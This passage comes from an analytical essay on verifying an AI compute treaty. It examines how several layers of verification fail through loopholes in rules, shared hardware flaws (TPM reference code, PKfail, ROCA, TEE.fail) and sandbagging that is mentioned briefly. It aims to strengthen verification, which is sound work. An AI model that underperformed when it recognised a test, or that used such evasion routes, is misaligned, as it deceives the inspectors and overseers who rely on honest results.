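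The reply also assumes that infiltrating one builder does not make it easier to infiltrate the next, and the Swiss evidence gives some reason to doubt this. A fact sheet that GPDel received in 2007 said that many manufacturers of encryption devices built in weaknesses for certain customers, and that the United States and some of its allies were behind the practice. GPDel also found that a second Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services. An English commentary, *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), adds that SRF later named this company as Omnisec. A customer who bought from both Swiss companies would not have had two secure products, although Omnisec's insecure devices do not prove that a foreign service controlled it.

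Several governments can also benefit from one infiltration. According to the same commentary, the intelligence services of Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the Netherlands and France exchanged the algorithms of weakened Crypto AG devices. A state that had never infiltrated a builder might therefore learn from an ally how to defeat that builder's device.

Using several builders makes a violation harder to hide if they answer to rival governments, because one intelligence service is unlikely to control them all. Builders in several neutral countries may give less protection, since the same few large agencies could target all of them. But an inspected state has the most reason to suspect a device of spying when a rival's own industry built it. Using different builders is therefore a more convincing defence against cheating than against leaks.

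### Doing without a supplier that both sides trust

Inspecting the equipment would be better than relying on a supplier's nationality, but advanced chips are difficult to inspect. A data centre that both sides use for checking AI work would need chips that nobody in the supply chain, including companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and Micron, had tampered with. Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear what would make both sides confident that the chips meet this condition. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, cite a survey that found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary.

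One proposal is a gateway device in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides. It would sit on every data link between an AI data centre and the outside world, and would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in spare header fields. The verifier would receive only hashes, which serve as cryptographic commitments to the data. A passive optical splitter would give the inspected state a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the state could confirm that nothing else was leaving. Both sides would use a coin-flip protocol to jointly generate any random numbers the device needs.

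The hashes would also let the verifier take some of the choice away from the opponent. Once the hashes have fixed the record of what passed through the links, the verifier can pick records at random and demand the underlying data for checking in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random picks will include at least one of them with a probability of 96%. This holds however carefully the state chose which records to falsify, because the verifier controls the random selection. Detecting the falsification still requires a check that can distinguish false records from true ones.

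Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. The design depends on physical monitoring to ensure no data bypasses the gateway. The gateway would make it harder to send the results of a forbidden computation out of the data centre, but would not directly prevent the computation itself.

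## Loopholes in the rule that every layer checks

An opponent may be able to get past every layer by finding a loophole in the agreed rule, without studying any equipment. States usually publish their treaties, and each layer compares what it measures with the same rule. If the rule fails to cover some conduct that the parties meant to prevent, every layer will correctly report that the conduct complies. Better devices or more vendors will not help, because the devices contain no fault.

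Programs written to a wrong specification have the same problem, and testing does little about it. Bishop reports an experiment at KFK, a German nuclear research centre, in which developers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program in three languages. Of the 104 faults, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed only two of these, but 84 of the other 92.

This is probably because testers take the right answers from the same document as the programmers. When researchers reran the Project on Diverse Software, they found a shared fault in programs they had considered perfect. The fault had survived because the acceptance test was incorrect.

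### One model, four training jobs

Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations unless inspectors have approved the developer's safety plan, but does not define when separate jobs count as one run. Counters in the chips add up the operations in each job. Network monitors estimate the same total from the data the chips exchange, and inspectors read the job records and interview the engineers.

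A state trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, saves it, and continues training it in three more jobs of the same size. The finished model has taken 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 60% over the limit of 10²⁶. But the counters and the network monitors show four jobs, each at 40% of the limit, and the engineers can truthfully tell the inspectors that no job was larger. All three layers are certain to miss the model, however rarely they would miss a single oversized job.

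These layers are functionally diverse, which would protect the verifier against a faulty counter or a lying engineer. Their diversity does not help here because all three layers convert their evidence into the same quantity, operations per job, and compare it with the same limit. More accurate measurement would make detection slightly less likely, since a noisy meter might have raised a false alarm.

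An ambiguous rule is easier to discover than an incomplete one if builders read it differently, as the coding agents did with the angle rule, because their devices then give different results and somebody investigates. When everyone reads an incomplete rule the same way, nothing prompts them to ask whether it covers enough.

Some lawmakers have anticipated split training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and under a recital that total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with that of the original run.

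Counting cumulatively would catch the four-job model, but the verifier would have to establish which earlier models each job built on, and a counter that records only operations cannot show this. The broader rule can also apply to organizations it was not meant for. If a hospital used 2 × 10²⁴ operations to adapt a public model that had taken 9.9 × 10²⁵, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, and the hospital would need the inspectors' approval. The drafters would also have to decide whether the total for a small model trained on a larger model's answers includes the larger model's operations.

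Baker and colleagues treat choosing a rule and verifying it as separate problems, and their six layers address only verification. They acknowledge that a limit on operations or a benchmark score may not fully capture a goal such as preventing harmful capabilities. They also note that two small violations, one in declared computing and one in undeclared computing, could add up to a large one, and propose a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for each. This helps with that combination, but the four jobs in the example would each pass even under a limit of 5 × 10²⁵.

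A limit that works when the parties sign can also stop working later. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as factories make more and faster chips and developers find more efficient algorithms. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a training run at the legal limit would achieve what took eight times the limit at signing, and it would still pass the checks at every layer.

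### Chips designed to fit an export rule

American export controls show how quickly a company can redesign a product to fall outside a numerical rule. In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to export certain advanced chips to China. Its main definition covered chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. The score multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it processes.

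Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second and a score of 4,992. By November 2022, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but transferred only 400 gigabytes a second. It later sold a similarly modified version of its faster H100 chip as the H800. Nvidia said publicly, and correctly, that the A800 met the government's test. Every independent laboratory that measured the chip would have found its transfer rate below the limit.

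The rule was meant to restrict China's access to the computing power behind advanced AI. Slower connections make it harder to train one model on many chips, but they do not prevent it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the rule's condition on transfer rates, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added limits on performance density (the score divided by the chip's area), partly to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many smaller chips, which is the hardware equivalent of splitting a training run.

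Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits. Its score of 2,368 was less than a sixth of the H100's, but it had faster memory, which is valuable for running trained models. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, this time because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth.

The first correction took a year and the second another 18 months, although a single government could change the rule at will. Under a treaty, the state that benefits from a loophole may have to agree to close it. Negotiators should therefore settle how the parties can amend technical limits before any of them benefits from a loophole.

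### Cars that passed the laboratory test

Unlike Nvidia, which complied with the export rule, Volkswagen broke the law and relied on a gap in the test. American regulators certified cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised this test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emission controls properly during the test but switched to different settings on the road, where the cars emitted 10 to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the rules allowed.

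Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable gas analysers in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It admitted to the software only after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

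If regulators had built a second laboratory with analysers from another manufacturer and staff from another country, the cars would have passed there too, because the software responded to the test conditions and these would have been the same. The road test measured the same gas as the laboratory with a fairly similar kind of instrument, but it succeeded because it measured emissions in normal driving, which the law was meant to control.

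Verifiers could apply the same distinction to AI. A power meter from a second vendor is like the second laboratory, because it helps if the first meter is faulty but still measures the same thing. Testing what a finished model can do is closer to the road test. In the four-job example, it could reveal a dangerous model however the state had divided the training. But a developer might train the model to perform badly whenever it recognises a test, so inspectors would have to vary the tests and make some look like ordinary use.

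Functional diversity therefore protects against a bad rule only if the layers apply different tests. Using several kinds of sensor does not provide this protection if all their data is judged against one definition of a training run. The functionally different protection systems that Bishop prefers can provide it, because they can respond to different signs of danger and need not share one requirement.

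### Writing the specification twice

A more direct way to catch errors in a specification is to have two people write it independently. Knight and Leveson describe a method that C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues used for the software of a nuclear reactor's safety system. The researchers started with two independent specifications, each written in a formal language. They checked mathematically whether the two were consistent and corrected any errors this exposed before anyone wrote the programs.

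This method uses diversity to find faults, not to outvote them while the system is running. Once the authors have reconciled the two specifications, the programmers work from an agreed account of what the software must do, which still contains any mistake that both authors made.

The specifications also need different authors. In an experiment by John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis, programmers worked from three specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three. Knight and Leveson call the independence of these specifications "syntactic only", and report that the experiment produced 21 related faults. A treaty with equally authoritative English and Chinese texts would have much the same weakness if both were translations of one draft.

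Bishop is doubtful about routinely using several specifications. In the experiments he reviewed, formal notation reduced omissions and ambiguities, but it was uncertain how well diverse specifications prevented common design faults. They also created a risk that the versions would solve slightly different problems. He says developers would in practice use one good specification method, unless they could show that the different specifications were mathematically equivalent.

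For a treaty, two teams could start from the same statement of purpose and write the technical rules separately. They would then test both drafts on a long list of imagined cases, including jobs that continue earlier jobs, merged models and models trained on another model's output. If one draft counted the four jobs as a single run and the other did not, the negotiators would find the gap before signing. This would cost far less than building a second line of monitoring hardware. But it would miss any loophole that neither team had imagined, and negotiators sometimes leave a term vague because they can't agree on it.

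A different technique tests how much damage each part of a specification could do. In *Simulating Specification Errors and Ambiguities in Systems Employing Design Diversity*, Voas and Kassab give the example of a specification in which altitude is calculated by adding two quantities instead of subtracting one from the other. Every programmer who follows it correctly will make the same error.

To simulate such an error, Voas and Kassab run finished versions on a test input. They alter the altitude in one randomly chosen version, then add or subtract the same amount in all the others. If the voter's output changes, the system is sensitive to that instruction, and whoever wrote the instruction should check that it is right. To simulate an ambiguity, they make the change in only some of the versions. They tried the method on five versions of a traffic-light controller, which they admit was a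 toy example.

Negotiators could similarly alter each number and definition in a draft treaty, check the records of real training jobs against each altered version, and see which changes turn a pass into a violation. The numbers and definitions involved would deserve the closest review. But Voas and Kassab say their method cannot easily simulate an incomplete specification. If the draft doesn't define a training run, for example, negotiators have no definition to alter.

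### Why Boeing used one program

Design diversity can also make specification errors harder to catch, because it requires keeping the programming teams apart. Boeing gave this as its reason for not using diverse software in the flight controls of its 777 airliner. According to a page at the University of Bielefeld, the company planned to write the source code for the primary flight computers in three languages. It eventually used one program, written in Ada, and compiled it for three different microprocessors.

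Bernd, a contributor to the aviation forum PPRuNe, quotes the explanation from a paper by Boeing's Y. C. Yeh. In Boeing's experience, the most common source of error was a basic requirement that was wrong or misinterpreted. Close contact between the engineers who write requirements and the programmers reduces misinterpretation, and it lets the programmers warn the engineers about the software's limitations while the requirements are still in draft. Yeh argued that dissimilar software rules out this contact because the teams have to stay segregated.

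Boeing's choice protected the 777 against a design fault in one type of processor, but a mistake in the Ada source would have been present on all three types. Yeh reports Boeing's experience but gives no fault counts in the quoted passage, so it is hard to judge how much protection the company gained or gave up. Airbus did use diverse software, but Littlewood and colleagues note that the certification of its aircraft did not rely on that diversity.

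Teams that are kept apart can also still communicate. In the later flight-control experiments that Bishop reviews, teams sent questions to a coordinator, who broadcast corrections to everyone and checked that each team had acted on them. Failures in this process at UCLA led to two shared faults, which Bishop attributes to illegible text and a failure to respond to a specification change. Lyu and He used an improved process and found no specification faults after acceptance testing. The process needed a good specification to begin with. Lyu and He's teams asked an average of 11 questions each, while teams in the NASA experiment had asked 150, enough to overload a coordinator.

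These results weaken Boeing's argument but do not fully answer it. A coordinator can explain what a sentence means but may not be able to say whether the requirement is right, and an incorrect answer reaches every team. Companies building monitoring devices for a treaty could discuss the draft rule with negotiators first and work separately only once they begin their designs. They would probably find more gaps in it that way, but they would also start with the same understanding of the problem, including anything they had all misunderstood.

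### Rules stated by purpose

A treaty could instead ban the outcome it is meant to prevent, for example by forbidding developers to train a model above an agreed level of danger without approval, however they divide the work. This would cover the four-job model and probably many schemes that nobody has thought of. But a chip counter cannot measure danger, so people would have to judge whether a model was covered, and rival governments would often disagree. Developers could also struggle to know in advance whether a project was legal.

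When a technical rule cannot target the harm precisely, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a cautious threshold and reassessing it periodically. A purpose clause could supplement the threshold by letting the parties question conduct that stays within it but seems designed to defeat its purpose. American vehicle law likewise combined emission limits and a standard test with a ban on "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls in normal driving. Although Volkswagen's cars had passed the test, regulators could act under the existing law once they had evidence of the company's software. The A800, by contrast, fell outside the definition of a controlled chip, so the bureau had to write a new definition.

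A purpose clause would also make it easier for a hostile state to make unfounded accusations. The graduated responses that Baker and colleagues propose for ambiguous findings would limit the harm. The verifier could begin by asking for an explanation and then investigate the specific project or demand more intrusive checks on it. It would seek a temporary pause of the computing cluster or a partial penalty only if the doubt remained. In the four-job case, asking why each job began from the previous one's saved model might be enough to expose the scheme, if somebody was looking at the jobs together.

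## Shared parts found beneath products from different vendors

Even when the rule is sound, two monitoring devices can miss the same violation because both contain the same faulty part. The buyer may not know about the part, since it can come from a supplier several steps removed from the device's vendor. Over the past decade, security researchers have found many faulty parts shared by competing products. Several were in the hardware that signs attestations, on which the chip-based verification layer would depend.

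### Reference code in security chips

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small chip, or a protected program inside a larger chip, that stores a computer's secret keys and signs statements about its software. Many companies make TPMs. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, writes the common specification and publishes a reference implementation, a working program that manufacturers can adapt instead of writing their own.

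*Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code*, from the security company Quarkslab, describes two places where the code doesn't properly check the length of a command. The researchers found the faults in every virtual TPM they tested, including Microsoft's, VMware's and the open-source libtpms, and in a physical chip from Nuvoton. The core of the TPM in Google's cloud service, which looked like another separate product, came from code that IBM had extracted automatically from the specification.

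CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the findings in February 2023. Its *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* (2023) warns that someone who can send commands to a flawed TPM might read or overwrite its protected data. The effects varied between products. One fault makes a TPM read two bytes past the end of a command. In VMware's product those bytes could be left over from an earlier command, but in Microsoft's they were always zeros because Microsoft's product cleared the unused space first. The Trusted Computing Group corrected the specification, and companies including Microsoft and Nuvoton issued fixes or advisories.

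A third fault in the reference code became public in June 2025. CERT/CC's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) lists AMD, Qualcomm and the German chipmaker Infineon as affected. Intel's *TPM 2.0* (2025) reports the fault in Intel's firmware too. Intel expected only a temporary loss of service, while AMD thought an attacker might be able to read stored data. Some AMD processors contain two TPMs, AMD's own and one in Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* lists corrections for both, so requiring signatures from each would not have avoided the fault. AMD sent the corrections to computer manufacturers from September 2024 to July 2025.

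Intel researchers then found two more flaws, which CERT/CC disclosed in *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (August 2026). These matter more for verification, because either could let someone with privileged access to a machine produce false attestations that seem to come from a genuine TPM. One lets an attacker obtain a certificate for a false key, and the other leaks information through how long decryption takes. Both flaws affected AMD and Intel, so a verifier who required attestations from these two rival processor makers would have been exposed through each.

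Three other suppliers had more mixed records.

| Supplier | 2023 flaws | 2025 flaw | 2026 false-key flaw | 2026 timing flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Not affected | Several chip models affected | No answer in CERT/CC's record | No answer in CERT/CC's record |
| STMicroelectronics | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Ten chip models affected |
| libtpms | Affected | A related flaw | Not affected | Not affected as normally built |

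Infineon reviewed the code and tested a chip, which confirmed that its chips avoided the first faults because they handled the faulty commands differently, but the next fault did affect them.

STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, had the best record. In *STSAFE-TPM assessment of vulnerability VU#782720*, it reported no vulnerability from the 2023 flaws. *Inapplicability of TCGVRT0009 to STSAFE-TPM products* (2025) explains that the company's TPMs do not rely on the reference code, and *Inapplicability statement of TCGVRT0010 for STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) rules out the false-key flaw. But *Applicability of security vulnerability TCG VRT0011 on STSAFE-TPM products* (2026) reports that ten older models had the timing flaw. The company does not explain why. Cryptographers have known about this type of weakness since 2001, and the company's engineers may have independently made the same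 mistake that appears in the reference code, much as four of Knight and Leveson's students separately compared cosines instead of angles. If so, writing the code from scratch protected STMicroelectronics against most of the shared faults, but not against a mistake that programmers can make independently.

libtpms has the opposite history. Its developers started from the reference code, but an earlier repair had already closed the false-key flaw, and normal builds leave the vulnerable type of decryption to a separate cryptographic library, OpenSSL. Two products with a common ancestor can therefore differ in the part that fails. Any other device that uses OpenSSL would share that library with libtpms, though.

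Repairs are slow because an update usually needs work from both the TPM's maker and the computer's. A remote verifier also has difficulty confirming that a machine has installed an update, since the usual evidence is a statement signed by the TPM that had the flaw. The Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) recommends assuming that any TPM may be vulnerable and changing the attestation procedure so that it remains reliable even if the TPM is. Newer TPMs can support keys tied to a firmware version, which let a verifier confirm the version without trusting the firmware. Eight of the ten STMicroelectronics models have no firmware fix, only workarounds in the systems that use them.

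### A test key that went into finished products

The next case involves a shared key. When a computer starts, Secure Boot checks that the computer's manufacturer has approved the software. The platform key controls all the lists of approved and forbidden software, so each manufacturer is supposed to generate its own and keep the private half secret.

In July 2024 the security company Binarly reported that hundreds of products had shipped with a test key from American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies startup firmware to computer makers. Binarly's *PKfail* reports that the problem affected machines with x86 and ARM processors, the two main processor families. TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue* names ten brands, including Acer, Dell, Fujitsu, HP, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro, which are competitors based in several countries. AMI had labelled the key "DO NOT TRUST"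 to tell manufacturers to replace it, but they had not.

The private half also leaked. Binarly's *BRLY-2024-005* (2024) reports that the researchers found a private key in data from a breach at a manufacturer that worked with AMI. Anyone with that key could approve their own startup software on every machine that trusted it. Such a leak could undermine a treaty attestation that relied on Secure Boot to keep unapproved software off a machine.

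Two months after setting up a free service for checking firmware, Binarly (2024) reported that 8.5% of the submitted images contained an untrusted platform key. Owners chose what to submit, so this figure is not an estimate for all computers. According to TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive*, the submissions also revealed affected products with firmware from AMI's competitors Insyde and Phoenix, and Binarly found non-production keys in voting machines, medical devices and cash machines. Manufacturers have issued new firmware, and CERT/CC points owners to a tool from Microsoft and its partners for replacing the key.

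Unlike a fault in code, a shared key is easy to detect. Inspectors could extract the public keys from two devices and compare them in minutes, without either maker's source code. In this case, the certificate also contained a warning.

### One supplier's library in many products

A cryptographic library caused a larger shared failure in 2017. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, showed that a library on Infineon's security chips generated RSA keys from primes with a special structure. This left so few possible primes that an attacker could feasibly compute some private keys from the public ones. The library had contained the flaw, known as ROCA, since at least 2012.

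The library was in products that would have looked varied to a customer. It was in Infineon's TPMs, which several computer makers built into laptops, and in identity cards, smart cards and some of Yubico's security keys. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu all issued updates or guidance. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on roughly 750,000 national identity cards until their holders updated them. It moved the cards to elliptic-curve keys, which did not use the flawed method.

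Independent laboratories had certified some of the affected devices under two demanding security standards, but the certification process did not reveal the problem. A treaty body therefore could not assume that certifying two devices separately would reveal a fault in a library they share.

Outsiders could detect the flaw from public keys alone. In *The Million-Key Question* (2016), an overlapping team led by Petr Svenda had analysed more than 60 million RSA keys from 22 software libraries and 16 kinds of smart card, and found that the keys often carry traces of the method that produced them. Inspectors might use similar tests on other outputs, such as random numbers or the errors in sensor readings, to look for parts that suppliers have not declared. Such tests can show that two devices probably share a source, but they cannot rule out shared parts.

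LogoFAIL, which Binarly disclosed in December 2023, affected even more brands. It is a set of about two dozen flaws in the code that displays a manufacturer's logo while a computer starts. A specially prepared image could make the firmware run an attacker's code before Secure Boot and other protections took effect. Most computer makers buy this firmware from AMI, Insyde or Phoenix, so one supplier's flaws appeared in machines from many brands.

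But the three suppliers used different collections of image-reading programs, each with its own faults, so the flaws were not all copies of one another. The suppliers seem to have overlooked the same risk, since image files had long been a familiar way to attack other software, but firmware developers had given little attention to the logo. A buyer who chose three computers with firmware from three suppliers would probably have had three vulnerable machines, though perhaps not all vulnerable to the same image.

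Differences in how manufacturers used the code made the flaws harder to exploit on some machines. Many Dell computers contained the flaws but did not let users replace the logo, and they protected the image as part of the firmware. The suppliers and computer makers have released updates. A year later, however, researchers found prototype malware that used one of the flaws on machines without the fix.

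### The same design choice by rival chipmakers

Products can fail together without sharing any code, key or supplier. Intel and AMD compete in server processors, and each designed its own trusted execution environment for protecting code and data. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they could extract secrets from both companies' environments by physically monitoring the connection between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000.

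The common weakness was the way the processors encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same location twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can learn something from the repetition. Adding a counter that changes at every write would prevent this, but the processor would have to store and check the counters. Intel had used such counters in an earlier version that protected only a small amount of memory. When customers wanted to protect whole servers, the overhead became too great, and Intel and AMD each chose encryption without counters.

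The researchers also obtained the keys that Intel's processors use to sign attestations, which let them forge convincing ones. This also affected Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips, which relies on a protected environment in the server's main processor. A verifier who cannot trust the processor's attestation cannot be sure that the AI work is running under protection. In a stack with attestations from both Nvidia and Intel, the Nvidia attestation would therefore depend partly on the Intel one.

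Intel and AMD responded that these features are not meant to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. That limit is reasonable for a customer who rents computers from a well-guarded cloud provider. Under a treaty, though, the inspected state owns the building and can easily open the machines. As the Oxford report's warning about physical access implies, attestations from both companies would then add little to an attestation from one, unless seals, cameras or inspectors keep people away from the memory.

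Rival companies are quite likely to make such choices the same way, because they sell to similar customers and face the same costs. A treaty could specify the expensive alternative, but its parties would have to pay for processors that the commercial market has mostly rejected. Chips from both companies may also depend on the same few memory makers and factories.

### Products whose faults were mostly different

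Studies of ordinary bugs give a much better impression of diversity than these incidents, which could suggest that all complex products fail together. Gashi, Popov and Strigini (2004), in *Fault Diversity among Off-The-Shelf SQL Database Servers*, collected 181 bug reports for four database products: Oracle, Microsoft SQL Server, PostgreSQL and Interbase. Companies and volunteers had developed these products separately for years, without aiming to make them diverse. Where possible, the researchers took the commands that triggered each bug in one product and ran them on the others.

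Few of the bugs made a second product fail, and none made more than two fail. Four of the 181 (about 2%) produced identical wrong results in two products, so comparing the products' answers would not have revealed them. In most of the other cases, someone running two products side by side would have noticed a disagreement or a crash. In a 2007 follow-up, the same researchers found that even using two releases of one product would have protected users against a significant share of the faults.

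This is stronger evidence than a list of vulnerabilities, because the researchers ran the commands and observed the failures. However, some commands could not run on every product, because each has its own dialect of the database language and its own special features. The study also counted bugs without measuring how often each one caused a failure in use, so the 2% is not the chance that two databases will give the same wrong answer. The figure would also miss bugs that no user had reported because the wrong result looked plausible.

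*OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar result for operating systems. The study used about 15 years of records for 11 operating systems in the US National Vulnerability Database to see how often one vulnerability affected two systems, since an attacker could use it to break into both. Not counting vulnerabilities in application programs or those that require local access, more than half of the 55 pairs of systems had at most one vulnerability in common over the whole period. Systems from one family, such as two versions of Windows, shared many more.

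That seems a very good result, although a determined government may need only one shared vulnerability. Some of the shared vulnerabilities came from the rules of internet communication. In 2008, researchers disclosed that attackers could exhaust a computer's resources by abusing the way TCP, the standard method for sending data reliably, manages connections. Linux, Windows and systems based on BSD Unix had separate code, but all were affected because they had to follow the same protocol.

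Ilir Gashi is an author of both studies, so they are not entirely separate evidence. But they used different products and methods, and their agreement makes it less likely that the low overlap was specific to databases.

### Ethereum's separately written clients

The blockchain Ethereum is probably the closest thing to a public, continuous test of N-version programming. Thousands of computers must agree on each new block of transactions. Their owners can choose among several programs, called clients, that separate teams wrote from one specification in different programming languages. Since 2022 each computer has needed two clients, one to execute transactions and another to vote on blocks. A block becomes final when computers representing two-thirds of the deposited money have voted for it.

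Having several clients has kept Ethereum running several times when one of them failed. In September 2016 an attacker sent transactions that made the most popular client, Geth, run out of memory and crash, but computers running the Parity client kept working. In January 2024 a fault stopped the Nethermind client, which served roughly 8% of validators (the participants who vote on blocks), from processing new blocks, while the rest of the network continued. In December 2025 a fault in the Prysm client took many validators offline and participation fell to about 75%. The network could still make blocks final, but it could not have done so if the same fault had struck a client with more than a third of the deposited money.

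The share of users on each client therefore matters as well as the number of clients. Five clients give little protection if one of them runs on 80% of the computers. A treaty body would have the same problem if it bought monitoring devices from five makers but put one maker's device in most data centres.

Ethereum has also had joint failures. In May 2023 the network twice stopped finalizing blocks, the second time for about an hour. The trigger was a set of unusual votes that referred to old blocks, a difficult demand in Eckhardt and Lee's terms. The votes required so much extra calculation that Prysm, written in Go, and Teku, written in Java, both became overloaded. Lighthouse, written in Rust, processed the votes with less computation and kept working.

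In February 2025, the Holesky test network failed because three clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong address for a contract that receives deposits. Most of the network used these clients, so the majority accepted a block that it should have rejected. Two less popular clients, Erigon and Reth, had the right address. The test network took about two weeks to recover. Separate teams had written the three faulty clients in different languages (Go, C# and Java), but this did not help because the error was in a setting.

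Many of the clients that vote on blocks also use the same library, blst, to check signatures. A fault in it could affect clients that have almost nothing else in common. But blst has been carefully reviewed, and writing a worse library for the sake of diversity might increase the overall risk.

Ethereum's conditions are also more favourable than those of treaty verification. Its clients constantly process the same blocks, so a disagreement shows up quickly, and validators lose money while their client is broken. Developers compare clients on large numbers of test inputs before each upgrade. The outputs of a power meter and a network tap are harder to compare directly, and a missed violation leaves no sign.

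### Why incident records cannot give a rate

These cases cannot be used to estimate how often two products from different vendors share a serious fault. Researchers gain more attention for finding a flaw in a shared part than for finding one in a single product, and they have reason to look where one discovery will affect hundreds of devices. These flaws also tend to get names and websites, and nobody publishes a report when two products turn out to have nothing in common. Known incidents therefore overstate the proportion of all faults that are shared.

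The records also omit shared faults that nobody has found. The ROCA vulnerability went unnoticed for at least five years, and a hostile intelligence service that discovered such a flaw first would keep it secret. These two biases work in opposite directions, and we have no good way to tell which is larger.

Vulnerability databases record what people report, which can differ from how products actually behave. CERT/CC's 2026 record lists the status of 31 of 37 vendors as "unknown", including the Trusted Computing Group, which maintains the faulty code. Its 2025 record does the same for more than 70 of 92 vendors. Intel is one of them, although Intel (2025) published a list of its affected products on the day the record first appeared. Infineon's confirmation is dated October 2025, more than four months after the record first appeared. Anyone who treated "unknown" as "not affected" would have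 greatly underestimated the overlap.

The definite answers are not always clear either. The 2023 CERT/CC record marks the operating system NetBSD as affected, but the accompanying statement begins with a denial. The vendors marked "not affected" include 7-Zip, a file-compression program with no need for a TPM. Counting 7-Zip as a product that avoided the fault would make diversity look more effective than it was.

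One mistake can also have several entries. In 2025 the flaw in the reference code and the related flaw in libtpms received different identification numbers, so matching by those numbers shows no vulnerability common to AMD's TPM and libtpms. The libtpms developers also fixed a flaw under a 2021 number and considered it specific to their product. In 2026 it emerged that the fix had also closed one of the reference-code flaws, which was still present in AMD's and Intel's products. Studies that match identification numbers, as Garcia and colleagues did, will miss these kinds of overlap. Garcia and two of his co-authors tried to address this in *Lazarus* (2019), a later system that also groups vulnerabilities with similar descriptions.

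The case evidence shows where common faults come from much better than it shows how often they occur. It gives inspectors a reason to examine specific parts of two devices before accepting a claim that the devices fail independently.

### Questions for the makers of two devices

A treaty body comparing two attestation or monitoring devices could start with these questions. It should ask for evidence with each answer, because several of the companies above probably did not know what their own products contained.

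- Did either maker copy or adapt sample code from a standard, and which outside libraries does each device use? The answer has to cover suppliers' suppliers. Inspectors can check it by comparing the finished software, because a maker's list may be incomplete.
- Who generated each key in the devices, and does any key appear in both? This includes test keys and the keys that authorise updates.
- If the makers wrote their code separately, have inspectors tested both devices for well-known mistakes? STMicroelectronics' experience with the timing flaw is a reason not to skip this when a maker has avoided the reference code.
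- What does each design assume about the person who has physical control of it? If both makers exclude attacks by the owner, the two devices may fail together in an inspected state's data centre.
- Would one device's report still be believable if the other were completely compromised? Nvidia's reliance on the server's processor suggests that the answer can be no even when the devices have different makers and different jobs.
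- Do both devices load the same settings, lists or reference values, and who checks those?
- How would each maker repair a serious flaw, how long would the repair take to reach every site, and how could the verifier confirm it without trusting the flawed device? A device that nobody can repair may have to be replaced, and the other one would have to do without it in the meantime.
- Has anybody given both devices the same difficult inputs and recorded the cases in which both failed? Gashi, Popov and Strigini could do this for databases because they had both the products and a collection of known bugs. A treaty body would need the right to buy spare devices, test them in its own laboratory and keep a record of every fault found in either one.

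## Machine-learning verifiers that make the same mistakes

Two monitoring devices that share no code, keys or suppliers can still miss the same violation if each relies on a trained model and the two models make the same mistakes. Inspectors cannot detect this from a list of parts, so they need a count of the errors the two models share. Researchers have made such counts for many language models, but hardly any for the models that would monitor AI chips.

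### Where verifiers would use learned models

Baker and colleagues suggest that measurements such as power draw could reveal whether a data centre is developing AI or only running it for users. The two activities load a chip differently. To train a model, a chip runs it on some data, works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. Running a finished model, called inference, takes only the first of these steps.

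Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models absent from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. Their random forest identified training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip.

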